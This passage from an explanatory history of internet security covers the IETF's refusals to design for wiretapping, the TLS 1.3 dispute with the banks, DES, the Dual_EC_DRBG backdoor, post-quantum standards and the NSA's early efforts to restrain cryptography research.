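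These changes came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The mandate probably had the smallest direct effect, since it covered only one government's sites. Browser makers had much more reach, because a handful of companies could show a warning to nearly everyone who used the web. Cerf, who works for Google, says the company pushed hard for both HTTPS and DNSSEC, yet DNSSEC is still rare. One likely reason is that Google could use its popular browser to pressure websites into adopting HTTPS, but had no equally strong way to make domain owners sign their DNS records.

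There is no good estimate of what the long delay cost. Bommasani and colleagues say that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but they also put consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither figure separates out the harm that better protocols would have prevented. Bellovin thought in 2004 that most internet security problems came from faulty software, and encrypted protocols would not have removed those problems.

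### Would a secure internet have succeeded?

Although Diffie had more reason than most to want encryption everywhere, he thinks it was "incredibly lucky" that the early designers could not make the network secure. He argues that a secure network would have become a closed system for military command, and that if its operators had been able to exclude people, "it would keep the startups out".

The military's own systems give this some support. One of them, Blacker, put an encryption device between each computer and the network. Bellovin wrote in 1989, in a passage he later said contained errors, that the device had to get permission from one central office and keys from another before it contacted a new destination. This arrangement makes sense for secret data, but it is hard to imagine the web growing as it did if every new site had needed such an office's approval.

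Supporters of the early internet can also point to its main rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The International Organization for Standardization and an international telecommunications committee developed OSI in the 1980s, with backing from the European Community, national telephone administrations and large computer makers such as IBM. National delegations spent years negotiating complete specifications before anyone had built working versions. Satisfying so many interests made the standards very complicated, and different companies' products had trouble working together. The internet's engineers expected a proposal to come with working software. By the early 1990s many OSI committees were organising their work by email over TCP/IP, the system they were trying to replace. The growth of the web after 1993 ended any realistic chance of replacing it.

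An insider's opinion piece on CircleID (2019) emphasizes politics more. It says the US government cut off its support for OSI, and that companies that had backed TCP/IP spent millions on lobbying and publicity. This may have hastened OSI's end, but TCP/IP already had a large and fast-growing base of university users.

OSI's failure is a good argument against designing everything by committee in advance. We can learn much less from it about security, because OSI differed from TCP/IP in many other ways, and its complexity and late arrival are enough to explain why it lost. The part of OSI that has survived most successfully is a security standard, the X.509 certificate format, which HTTPS uses.

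The designers had fair reasons for leaving out full encryption in the 1970s. It was slow, distributing the keys was impractical until public-key cryptography matured, and a system strict enough to protect military secrets might have put off the people who made the internet useful. Those reasons do not justify leaving out safeguards that needed little computation. A server needs a new starting number only once per connection, and Bellovin pointed out in 1989 that even slow software could encrypt that number to make it unpredictable. The reasons also do not justify leaving encryption out of the web in the 1990s, when public-key cryptography was twenty years old and companies were already preparing to take payments online.

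Cerf was right that encryption could be added later, but he was judging the technical problem. The harder problem was that the people who had to pay for each addition were often not the ones who would benefit, and by the time the additions were ready, nobody could simply switch off the old version. It was easier to set conditions for protocols that were still being designed. The Internet Engineering Task Force had declined to design for wiretapping, and by 2004, according to Bellovin, it would also no longer standardise a protocol if the only login method it required was an unencrypted password.

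## The internet standards body that refused to design for wiretapping

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the specifications for TCP/IP, TLS and many other internet protocols. It publishes them, along with policy statements, in numbered documents called RFCs ("requests for comments"). Anyone can take part, and almost all working group activity happens on mailing lists, according to SF Bay ISOC's *Report From the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) Meeting 99*.

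The groups decide by rough consensus. A group's chairs judge whether most people agree and whether the group has dealt with the serious objections, rather than counting votes. At meetings, the chairs often ask people to hum for or against a proposal and compare the volume. A proposal normally goes no further if the participants are divided over it.

### Security Considerations and RFC 1984

Every RFC must have a "Security Considerations" section, in which its authors discuss how someone might attack their proposal. An editor can easily check that the section is there, but not that the authors thought hard about possible attacks. In 2003 the IETF published guidelines on what the section should contain.

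The IETF's leaders set out their position on encryption in RFC 1984, *IAB and IESG Statement on Cryptographic Technology and the Internet* (Baker and Carpenter, 1996). The statement came from the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which oversee the internet's architecture and standards. They opposed export controls on encryption, limits on key length, outright bans, and compulsory key escrow, in which a government or another third party holds copies of users' keys. The US government had recently promoted escrow with its Clipper chip.

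Baker and Carpenter argued that if one country could break a deliberately weakened system, other countries, large companies and some criminals could too. They also argued that escrow would create a new place to attack and do little to help the police catch careful criminals, who could encrypt a message with their own software before putting it through the escrowed system.

The RFC Editor's *BCP 200, RFC 1984 on IAB and IESG Statement on Cryptographic Technology* (2015) announced that the IETF had raised RFC 1984 to a Best Current Practice, a more authoritative status. In *Last Call* (2015), a mailing-list exchange about the change, Roy Fielding objected that none of the protocols he and his colleagues developed in the 1990s had required strong cryptography. They had assumed that somebody would add it in a lower layer. Another participant remembered a strong belief that IPsec, the IETF's protocol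 for encrypting packets, would provide it. By either account, the IETF was clearer in 1996 about what governments should not do than about what its own protocols had to include.

### Why the IETF said no to wiretapping

Wiretapping came up because telephone calls were moving to the internet. One working group was designing a protocol that the parts of an internet telephone switch would use to communicate. Telephone equipment makers were used to building in wiretapping features, often because the law required them, and some members of the group asked whether the protocol should include them too. In October 1999 the IESG put the question to the whole IETF, according to ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions between the IETF and governments' policies*.

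Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list called Raven to discuss it, though only about a tenth posted. Twenty-nine people then spoke at a meeting in Washington. Many opposed adding the features and very few strongly supported it, but a sizable part of the audience abstained in the show of hands.

IAB and IESG's *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000), also known as RFC 2804, announced that the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when it wrote standards. The main reasons were:

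- **Different laws.** People use IETF standards in many countries, whose wiretapping laws vary widely. A body that covers a single jurisdiction is better placed to meet that jurisdiction's laws.
- **Complexity.** A wiretapping feature makes a protocol more complicated, which tends to introduce security flaws. Somebody also has to protect access to the wiretap.
- **Weaker security for everyone.** To support wiretaps, an encrypted conference call must be able to give the key to a listener without the participants finding out. The system can therefore guarantee their privacy only as long as nobody uses the wiretap, and the added function makes it less secure even then.
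- **Limited need.** Police could already tap unencrypted traffic with ordinary network tools. If users encrypted their own traffic, the IETF saw no engineering solution that would let anyone tap it.

The IAB and IESG asked people who designed interception methods to publish them, so that others could look for flaws.

They also said that the IETF took no moral position on wiretapping, because its participants did not agree on one and because nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire". This is slightly less neutral than it sounds, since putting users' security ahead of convenience for the police is a value judgment. But avoiding the moral question let people who disagreed about wiretapping agree about engineering. Someone who thinks police wiretaps are essential can still believe that they don't belong in a global standard. The Asilomar organisers had similarly made agreement easier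 by discussing laboratory accidents and leaving out human genetic engineering.

### Mass surveillance as a design problem

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, about mass surveillance of internet traffic. The IETF discussed the disclosures at a meeting that November and published its response, RFC 7258, in May 2014.

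Farrell and Tschofenig (2014), in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, recorded a consensus that protocol designers should make mass surveillance much more expensive or infeasible where they can. They defined an "attack" as anything that subverts the intent of the people communicating without their agreement, whatever the attacker's motive. They argued that a protocol cannot keep out criminals while letting in a well-meaning government, because both would use the same techniques.

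The policy required designers to have a good answer if someone asked whether they had considered mass surveillance, but it did not require them to add a section on it to every RFC. Farrell and Tschofenig advised designers to get their main design choices reviewed early, since changing them late is "very costly". They also accepted that network managers need to monitor some traffic, and left engineers to balance that need against the risk of mass surveillance case by case.

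### The dispute over TLS 1.3

The IETF was by then designing version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. Earlier versions let a browser choose a secret, encrypt it with the server's long-term public key and send it to the server. Anyone with a copy of the matching private key could later decrypt every recorded session that used this method. Many banks put copies of their private keys on their own monitoring devices.

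TLS 1.3 dropped this method in favour of a Diffie-Hellman exchange with fresh secrets for each connection. A toy version uses two public numbers, 23 and 5:

1. The browser picks a secret number, 3. It divides 5³ by 23 and sends the remainder, 10.
2. The server picks a secret number, 7. It divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends the remainder, 17.
3. The browser divides 17³ by 23, and the server divides 10⁷ by 23. Both get a remainder of 14, which becomes their key.

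An eavesdropper sees only the 10 and the 17, and real systems use numbers so large that working backwards is impractical. If both sides then delete their secrets, someone who later steals the server's long-term key still can't recover the 14. This property is called forward secrecy.

In September 2016 BITS, which represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies, asked the working group to delay the new standard. Its members decrypted their internal traffic to detect fraud and malware and to trace faults. The law also required them to keep readable records of some employees' communications. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson answered, "My view concerning your request: no." He pointed out that the specification had dropped the old method about a dozen drafts earlier.

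BITS replied in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* that the IETF should consider private networks as well as the public internet. Someone had answered an earlier complaint in the same discussion by saying that anyone could have taken part just by joining a mailing list. That is true, but a bank's network staff had little reason to follow years of drafts about a protocol that already worked for them.

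*Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues, July 2017) proposed a way to keep the traffic readable. The server would use the same secret for every connection and give a copy to a monitoring device. In the toy example, a device that knew the server's secret, 7, could use the browser's 10 to calculate the key, 14.

Stephen Farrell, co-author of the 2014 policy, called this a "wiretapping draft" (Farrell, 2017, *wiretapping draft*). Supporters replied in slides for an IETF (2017) meeting in Prague that the owner of one end of a connection can always share its own keys, and that doing so is not wiretapping. They were right under the definition in RFC 2804, which applies only if none of the recipients know about the third party, because a bank that monitors its own server is a recipient that knows.

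The opponents had a better argument, which was that the method might spread beyond data centres. IETF's *Strengthening Internet Security and Accommodating Data Center Requirements* (2017), a personal view sympathetic to the banks, acknowledged the objection that no technical measure could confine the method to data centres. On a public website, the same reused secret would let a third party read visitors' traffic. At the Prague meeting, the chairs asked for a hum on whether to work on the problem, and Russ Housley, who co-wrote the proposal, reported that the room was evenly split.

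*TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2017) then proposed a version in which the client, such as a browser, had to agree to the monitoring. The working group debated it in London on 19 March 2018. According to the IETF minutes (2018), one participant warned that governments might force operators to hand over the keys, and another pointed out that a client could agree to share its key without knowing who would receive it. The final hum found "no consensus to adopt". According to the minutes, the crowd rejoiced two days later at the news that TLS 1.3 had been approved.

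The order of events probably mattered as much as the arguments. The working group had already removed the old method, so the banks needed consensus to add a monitoring option, and an even split was enough to block it. If the banks had objected before the removal, the same split might have kept the old method in.

### Interception outside the standards

In 2017 the banks' group BITS took its idea to ETSI, a European standards body, according to PortSwigger's *No going back on forward secrecy*. In late 2018 ETSI announced a variant of TLS called "eTLS", in which the server reuses its secret (ETSI, 2018). Two IETF security directors objected, mainly because the name suggested that the IETF had approved it. ETSI agreed to change the name to ETS. EFF, a digital rights group, said the variant's security was terrible.

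The directors acknowledged that ordinary TLS 1.3 software could connect to a server running the variant. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has since published its own guide to reading TLS 1.3 traffic inside a company's data centre (Newhouse 2025, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*). The IETF could refuse to endorse such methods but had no way to stop companies from using them.

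The standards body also could not override national laws. In the United States, the 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires telecommunications companies to build their systems to allow authorised wiretaps. Equipment makers built the necessary features, and some telephone standards bodies wrote them into their specifications.

### The 2024 break-in

In 2000 the IAB and IESG had warned that if a security system has a vulnerability, someone will probably exploit it sooner or later. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone networks. The next month FBI and CISA (2024) confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered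 law enforcement requests. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.)

Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) counts about 80 companies in the United States and abroad, and about 150 high-value targets. According to a senior FBI official quoted in the article, the hackers did not always get in through the wiretap systems. In two of the companies, they explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system.

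The break-in is good evidence for part of the engineers' warning, because spies did want access to the wiretap systems and the companies failed to protect them. Information about court-ordered requests is especially valuable to a foreign government because it may show which of its agents the FBI is watching. But the break-in doesn't show that CALEA let the hackers in. They exploited flaws in Cisco routers, and many of the systems they entered kept inadequate activity logs. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report for CISA that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks generally. The hackers could probably have stolen the call records even if there had been no wiretap systems.

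ASIS reports that officials responded partly by recommending that Americans use encrypted communications. That was awkward for governments that also wanted a way around encryption. Rules for the telephone companies have come more slowly. The US communications regulator adopted new safeguards and then rolled them back (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). The Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would have a group from government and industry write best practices, but companies would not have to follow them (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

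### The case for police access

Police argue that a court order to read a suspect's messages is useless if nobody can decrypt them. The European Union's ProtectEU strategy includes plans to develop lawful ways for police to access encrypted data (PC Format, *Unia Europejska*, 2025). The police argument has become stronger since 2000, when the IAB and IESG could say that existing tools would be enough in many cases because so much traffic was unencrypted. HTTPS is now normal, partly because of the IETF's own work, so police can read far less of what they intercept.

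Some of the evidence that police agencies cite is about a different problem, getting data from companies in other countries. The Brussels Times' *Europol warns sharp rise in data requests exposes fragility of global evidence* (2026) reports that more than half of criminal investigations now involve a request for electronic evidence held in another country. The agencies complain that countries have no common deadlines for companies to preserve data or answer requests. Setting common deadlines would help without weakening any protocol.

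One speaker at the Washington meeting argued more practically that somebody would build in wiretaps anyway, so the people who knew the technology best should do it. The 2024 break-in gives this some support, since the telephone companies ended up with poorly protected systems. But the IETF could not have made the companies install its design properly, and a flaw in a global standard would have affected networks everywhere.

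### Why the norm held inside the IETF

The IETF controlled its standards through its own publication process. Anyone who wanted interception in a standard had to win broad agreement in a public working group and then get the IESG's approval. Tony Rutkowski, who followed the London debate remotely, thought the banks' side had explained its needs very well. He still wrote, in *the IETF participant choice* (2018), that the result matched those of countless similar attempts over several decades.

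The people who refused also gave up little. The biologists who signed the Berg letter had to put off their own experiments, but most protocol designers had no use for a wiretapping feature. And because the IETF works across many countries, no single government could simply order it to change a standard.

It probably helped that the losing side could go elsewhere. Banks could turn to ETSI, and governments could impose duties directly on telephone companies, so neither had to control the IETF to get at least some of what they wanted. This made the norm easier to keep but limited the harm it could prevent. Browsers and websites that follow the IETF's TLS 1.3 specification get forward secrecy by default, but the specification doesn't protect an ordinary phone call on a network that is legally required to be able to tap it.

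## Encryption standards: secret advice, a planted weakness and open competitions

Anyone who reads a protocol's specification can see whether it includes a wiretapping feature. A weakness in an encryption method can be much harder to spot, because it may lie in a few numbers that only the designers can explain. The US government has published encryption standards since 1977, first through the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) and later through its successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's communications and breaks foreign codes. One of the standards was stronger than outsiders suspected, and another almost certainly contained a backdoor, a hidden way for a third party to read protected data.

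### Ciphers, keys and brute force

A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. In a computer, the key is a string of bits (ones and zeros). Designers assume that attackers know the method, so secrecy has to come from the key. An attacker can always try every key until the message makes sense, which is called a brute-force search. Cryptographers consider a cipher sound if nobody knows a much faster attack.

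Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the first US standard, which used 56 bits, had 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, keys. A machine that tests 90 billion keys a second would need about nine days to try them all, and on average it would find the right one in half that time.

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 52 minutes |
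| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

### How IBM and the NSA produced DES

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could record the message that authorises a payout and send it to the machine repeatedly. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), who helped design the cipher that IBM developed for this purpose, describes how it became a national standard.

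NBS wanted a single cipher for all the government's unclassified data. It asked for proposals in May 1973, received few responses, and asked again in August 1974. In Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), an NSA official recalls that the second request produced three submissions, two of them acceptable. One was based on the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message itself. It would have been secure, but distributing the keys would have been "horrendous". The NSA had decided not to submit a cipher because it expected few people to trust one.

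That left IBM's design, which NBS published for comment in March 1975, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, and adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES takes 64 bits of a message at a time, splits them in half and mixes the halves over 16 rounds. In each round it combines one half with part of the key and puts the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, which each replace six bits with four. The S-boxes matter most because an attacker could undo everything else in DES with simple algebra.

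Two features made outsiders suspicious. First, anyone could read the S-boxes, but IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen the numbers in them, saying that the NSA had asked it to keep some of the information secret. Many people wondered whether the tables concealed a trapdoor that only the NSA could use. Second, the key was short. The NSA had tried to get IBM to cut it from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56.

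The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated in late 1977 and released a short public summary the following April. The summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), concluded that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. The full study was classified, so people who distrusted the NSA's secret advice could not check the investigation for themselves.

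### What the S-boxes were hiding

The S-boxes contained a hidden defence against differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published around 1990. It works when an attacker can get the target's machine to encrypt messages the attacker has chosen.

The attacker picks two messages that differ in a known way. DES combines a message with the key by flipping the message's bits wherever the key has a 1. The key 0110, for example, turns 1010 into 1100 and 1001 into 1111. The original messages differ only in their last two bits, and so do the results. Any key would preserve this difference, so the attacker can follow it without knowing the key.

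The S-boxes disguise the difference unevenly. In one of them, a particular input difference produces the same output difference for eight of the 32 possible input pairs. An attacker who can link enough of these likely steps from one round to the next can eventually work out parts of the key.

Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* described an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The attack was still faster than brute force against 15 rounds, but the full 16 rounds held up well. In 1994, Coppersmith explained that IBM's team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it.

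One of IBM's rules was that no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs. Each S-box the difference passes through therefore multiplies the attacker's chance of success by at most a quarter. Other rules spread the difference so that it passed through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round. Over 16 rounds that is about 26 S-boxes, and the chance of guessing right at all of them is at most about one in 4²⁶, or one in 4.5 × 10¹⁵.

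Biham and Shamir later found a way to skip a few rounds, but they still needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages. The target's machine would have to encrypt all of them, which is more than a million gigabytes of data. Coppersmith reasonably calls the attack infeasible.

Coppersmith also says that IBM kept its design rules secret, after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack. The United States could use it against other countries' ciphers and wanted to keep that advantage. This was a real reason for secrecy, but the NSA would also have kept a trapdoor secret.

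It is unclear how much credit the NSA deserves for the S-boxes. Coppersmith gives most of it to IBM, the Senate committee found only indirect help, and the NSA official recalled "a few necessary changes". All these accounts come from participants or rely heavily on them. At a minimum, the NSA examined the S-boxes and let a strong design through.

### The short key

Outsiders could judge the key length without secret information by estimating how fast a machine might test keys. NBS held a workshop on the question in August 1976. Most participants thought a special-purpose machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and need six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try them all in a day.

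In 1977 Diffie and Hellman published the more alarming estimate that a $20 million machine would recover one DES key a day, according to Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge. Trying every key in a day means testing about 830 billion a second.

NBS officials answered that a search would take 17,000 years on their existing machinery, but the critics were worried about a machine built for the job. The Senate committee had a better defence, reporting that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES was more than adequate for at least five to ten years. As far as anyone outside the intelligence agencies knows, those scientists were right. But the government renewed the standard in 1987 and again in 1993, eWeek reports, well after the first five years had passed.

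By then the search was becoming cheap. Wiener (1994), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, set out a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. In July 1998 the digital rights group EFF and two companies, Cryptography Research and Advanced Wireless Technologies, announced in *DES Key Search Project* that they had built a key search machine. It found a key in a few days. The machine cost $220,000 according to Schneier's *The Legacy of DES* and $250,000 according to eWeek, close to a hundredth of what Diffie and Hellman had estimated.

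In his foreword to EFF (1998), Diffie predicted that even after this, people would keep using DES for decades because they had invested so much in DES equipment. More cautious users had already moved to triple-DES, which typically encrypts a message with one key, decrypts the result with a second, and encrypts it again with the first. This raised a simple brute-force search to 2¹¹² keys and let users keep the same basic cipher, but it was slower because every message went through DES three times.

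Nobody can say how much harm the short key did. Schneier reports that by the mid-1990s many people believed the NSA could break DES by brute force, but if the NSA or anyone else was reading DES traffic, they had good reason to keep it secret.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. An attacker who can predict those numbers can generate the same keys, no matter how good the cipher is. Most software gets its numbers from a generator, a procedure that calculates a long, random-looking series from a secret starting number.

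In 2006 NIST published a standard with four random number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It relied on two fixed constants, and the standard did not explain how they were chosen.

The toy arithmetic used earlier for TLS 1.3 shows why that mattered. Suppose the public constants are 5 and 10, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The generator's secret number is 7. It calculates 5⁷, gets a remainder of 17, and outputs 17.
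2. It calculates 10⁷, gets a remainder of 14, and keeps 14 as its next secret number.
3. The person who chose the constants knows that 10 is the remainder of 5³. That person sees the 17, calculates 17³, and also gets 14.

The chooser now has the generator's secret and can predict every later output, starting with 13. With numbers this small, anyone could find the hidden 3. Dual_EC_DRBG used points on an elliptic curve large enough to make finding the hidden link impractical. Someone who picked both constants at random would not know the link either, so outsiders could not tell from the constants whether the NSA knew it.

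Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a cryptography conference in August 2007 that whoever had produced the constants could have a backdoor. They did not accuse anyone of planting one. NIST could have fixed the problem by generating new constants in public, but it left the standard as it was for six more years.

Few developers had a technical reason to choose Dual_EC_DRBG, which was much slower than the alternatives. But the security company RSA made it the default in its BSAFE library, which Threatpost says was used in many encryption products. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014) repeats a report that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

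In September 2013, news reports based on Edward Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had sabotaged the generator. According to Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*, one document said the agency "became the sole editor" of the standard. NIST immediately advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. In April 2014, it removed the generator from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the public's lack of confidence (NIST, 2014). iTnews' *NIST formally chops NSA-tainted random number generator* reports that the removal became final in 2015.

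The evidence for a backdoor is circumstantial, since nobody has published the hidden number, but it is strong. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to promote a slow generator whose known flaw was easy to remove.

To an outsider, the S-boxes in 1977 and the constants in 2006 looked much alike, because in both cases the NSA had influenced unexplained numbers in a standard and would not discuss them. Suspicion was justified only in the second case. The agency's good record did not help people tell the difference and may have misled them, because after Coppersmith's disclosures an experienced cryptographer had some reason to think that the NSA's unexplained choices were improvements.

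Outsiders identified the real weaknesses early, the short key by 1976 and the suspicious constants in 2007. Neither discovery led to a prompt change, because the government had already chosen a design and companies could build it into products without worrying about the objection. Federal approval also let companies sell to the government, which encouraged them to adopt a bad standard as much as a good one.

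### Competitions in which anyone could attack

By the 1990s, many more people outside government could judge a cipher. Landau, writing in 2000 as an engineer at Sun Microsystems, credits the publication of DES with helping to create this community. Academic researchers had a cipher to study that the NSA had certified as secure, and many learned their trade by trying to break it.

In 1997 NIST asked for designs for a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), with keys of at least 128 bits. It accepted 15 candidates from several countries, published them and invited anyone to attack them. Cryptographers soon broke some of them. They found serious weaknesses in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose a Belgian design, Rijndael, in 2000 and made it the standard in 2001. The NSA also reviewed the finalists, but NIST did not have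 to rely on the NSA's assessment, because other specialists had published their own analyses.

NIST opened a similar process in 2016 for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods that computers use to agree on keys and sign data. AES does not need to be replaced because of this threat. Nobody had built such a computer, but an eavesdropper could record encrypted messages and decrypt them once someone did.

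Two of the candidates show how much the public attacks mattered:

- **Rainbow**, a signature scheme, had reached the final round when Ward Beullens, a cryptographer then at IBM, announced in February 2022 that he could recover a secret key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop.
- **SIKE**, a method for agreeing on keys, had just advanced to a further round in July 2022. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

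These flaws were at least as bad as the weakness in DES, but they did little damage because few people depended on either scheme. NIST could also drop a broken candidate because it had others, whereas in 1977 IBM's was the only one.

SIKE also shows how long public scrutiny can take. Researchers had known its underlying idea for more than a decade, and the attack came from an area of mathematics that few cryptographers had studied. If NIST had moved faster, it might have standardised SIKE before anyone found the attack. Mattsson (2025) asked NIST on its public mailing list to allow more time between the first draft and the final version of future standards, and to consider publishing several drafts. More time for review makes mistakes less likely, but it also keeps older methods in use for longer.

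### The standards in 2026

AES is still the standard cipher, and nobody has published a practical attack on it. In August 2024, NIST issued the first three post-quantum standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures (NIST, 2024). A fourth, the signature scheme FN-DSA, is late. NIST had a draft almost ready in 2025, according to Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update*, but *Falcon without floating-point* (Prest, 2026) still called FN-DSA a future standard in August 2026.

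ML-KEM has spread quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reports that most web servers and browsers support it, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage. Post-quantum signatures are less common, partly because they are less urgent. A future quantum computer could not forge a signature in a conversation that has already finished.

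In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To save computing time, they use lattices with extra structure, which the attack exploits. Anthropic had shared the work with outside cryptographers, who published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later. They found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The attack offers an advantage only if designers enlarge the lattices in a way that the standards do not.

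CIRG's cryptographers still expect the attack to improve. They advise people to keep moving to the new standards and to use hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. They also want NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, even if some are less efficient. This is sensible because several years of open review had not ruled out a new line of attack on two of the three finished standards.

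Days later, on 2 December, the NSA again gave advice that it would not fully explain. It urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In the advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use, but it did not identify those systems. In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies are not publishing their methods.

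Outsiders have had to guess at the rest. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer whom Tsai quotes, inferred from the advisory that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might work as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing but could not share the details. He told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

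This advice requires less trust than the NSA's contribution to Dual_EC_DRBG did. The agency recommends standards that came out of a public competition, and anyone who suspects its motives can use a hybrid that keeps an older method alongside the new one. If the older method turns out to be broken, the new one still protects the data.

The timetable is harder for outsiders to judge. In October NIST had published its plan for replacing the older methods, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves only after 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the weaknesses, now plan to finish moving their own systems off the older methods in the first half of 2027.

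## US attempts to restrain cryptography: voluntary review of papers and the Clipper chip

Long before it dealt with AI companies, the NSA asked researchers for restraint. In 1981 it began inviting university cryptographers to let it read their papers before publication, and the scheme lasted about a decade. In 1993 the government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but allowed the police to decrypt them. Almost nobody outside the government wanted it. Both efforts followed a discovery that the NSA would have preferred to keep secret.

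### The 1977 letter

Diffie and Hellman published their idea for public-key cryptography in 1976. Cryptographers at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had already worked it out in secret. They called it "non-secret encryption", according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the agency regarded the technique as classified but accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material.

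In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium with more of them. He warned that publishing such work might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director on the day Meyer wrote the letter, denied that the NSA had tried to suppress the research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

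The legal threat had some basis, because US export rules covered technical information as well as equipment. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how officials applied the rules even to open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might be listening. Stanford's lawyer thought Hellman could legally publish. He told Hellman that the university would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to prison for him. Two of Hellman's graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, let him present their papers, since a tenured professor could better survive a long court case. The symposium went ahead that October, and the government did nothing.

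By then it was probably too late to contain the idea. In August *Scientific American* had described RSA, a public-key system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had developed at MIT, and 7,000 people requested the technical report.

Hellman had earlier tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which areas of research he should stay out of. Its staff would not tell him, because the agency thought that even a list of sensitive subjects would reveal too much. This is a basic difficulty with restraint in a secret field. The Berg letter, by contrast, could name two types of experiment.

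### Secrecy orders and grants

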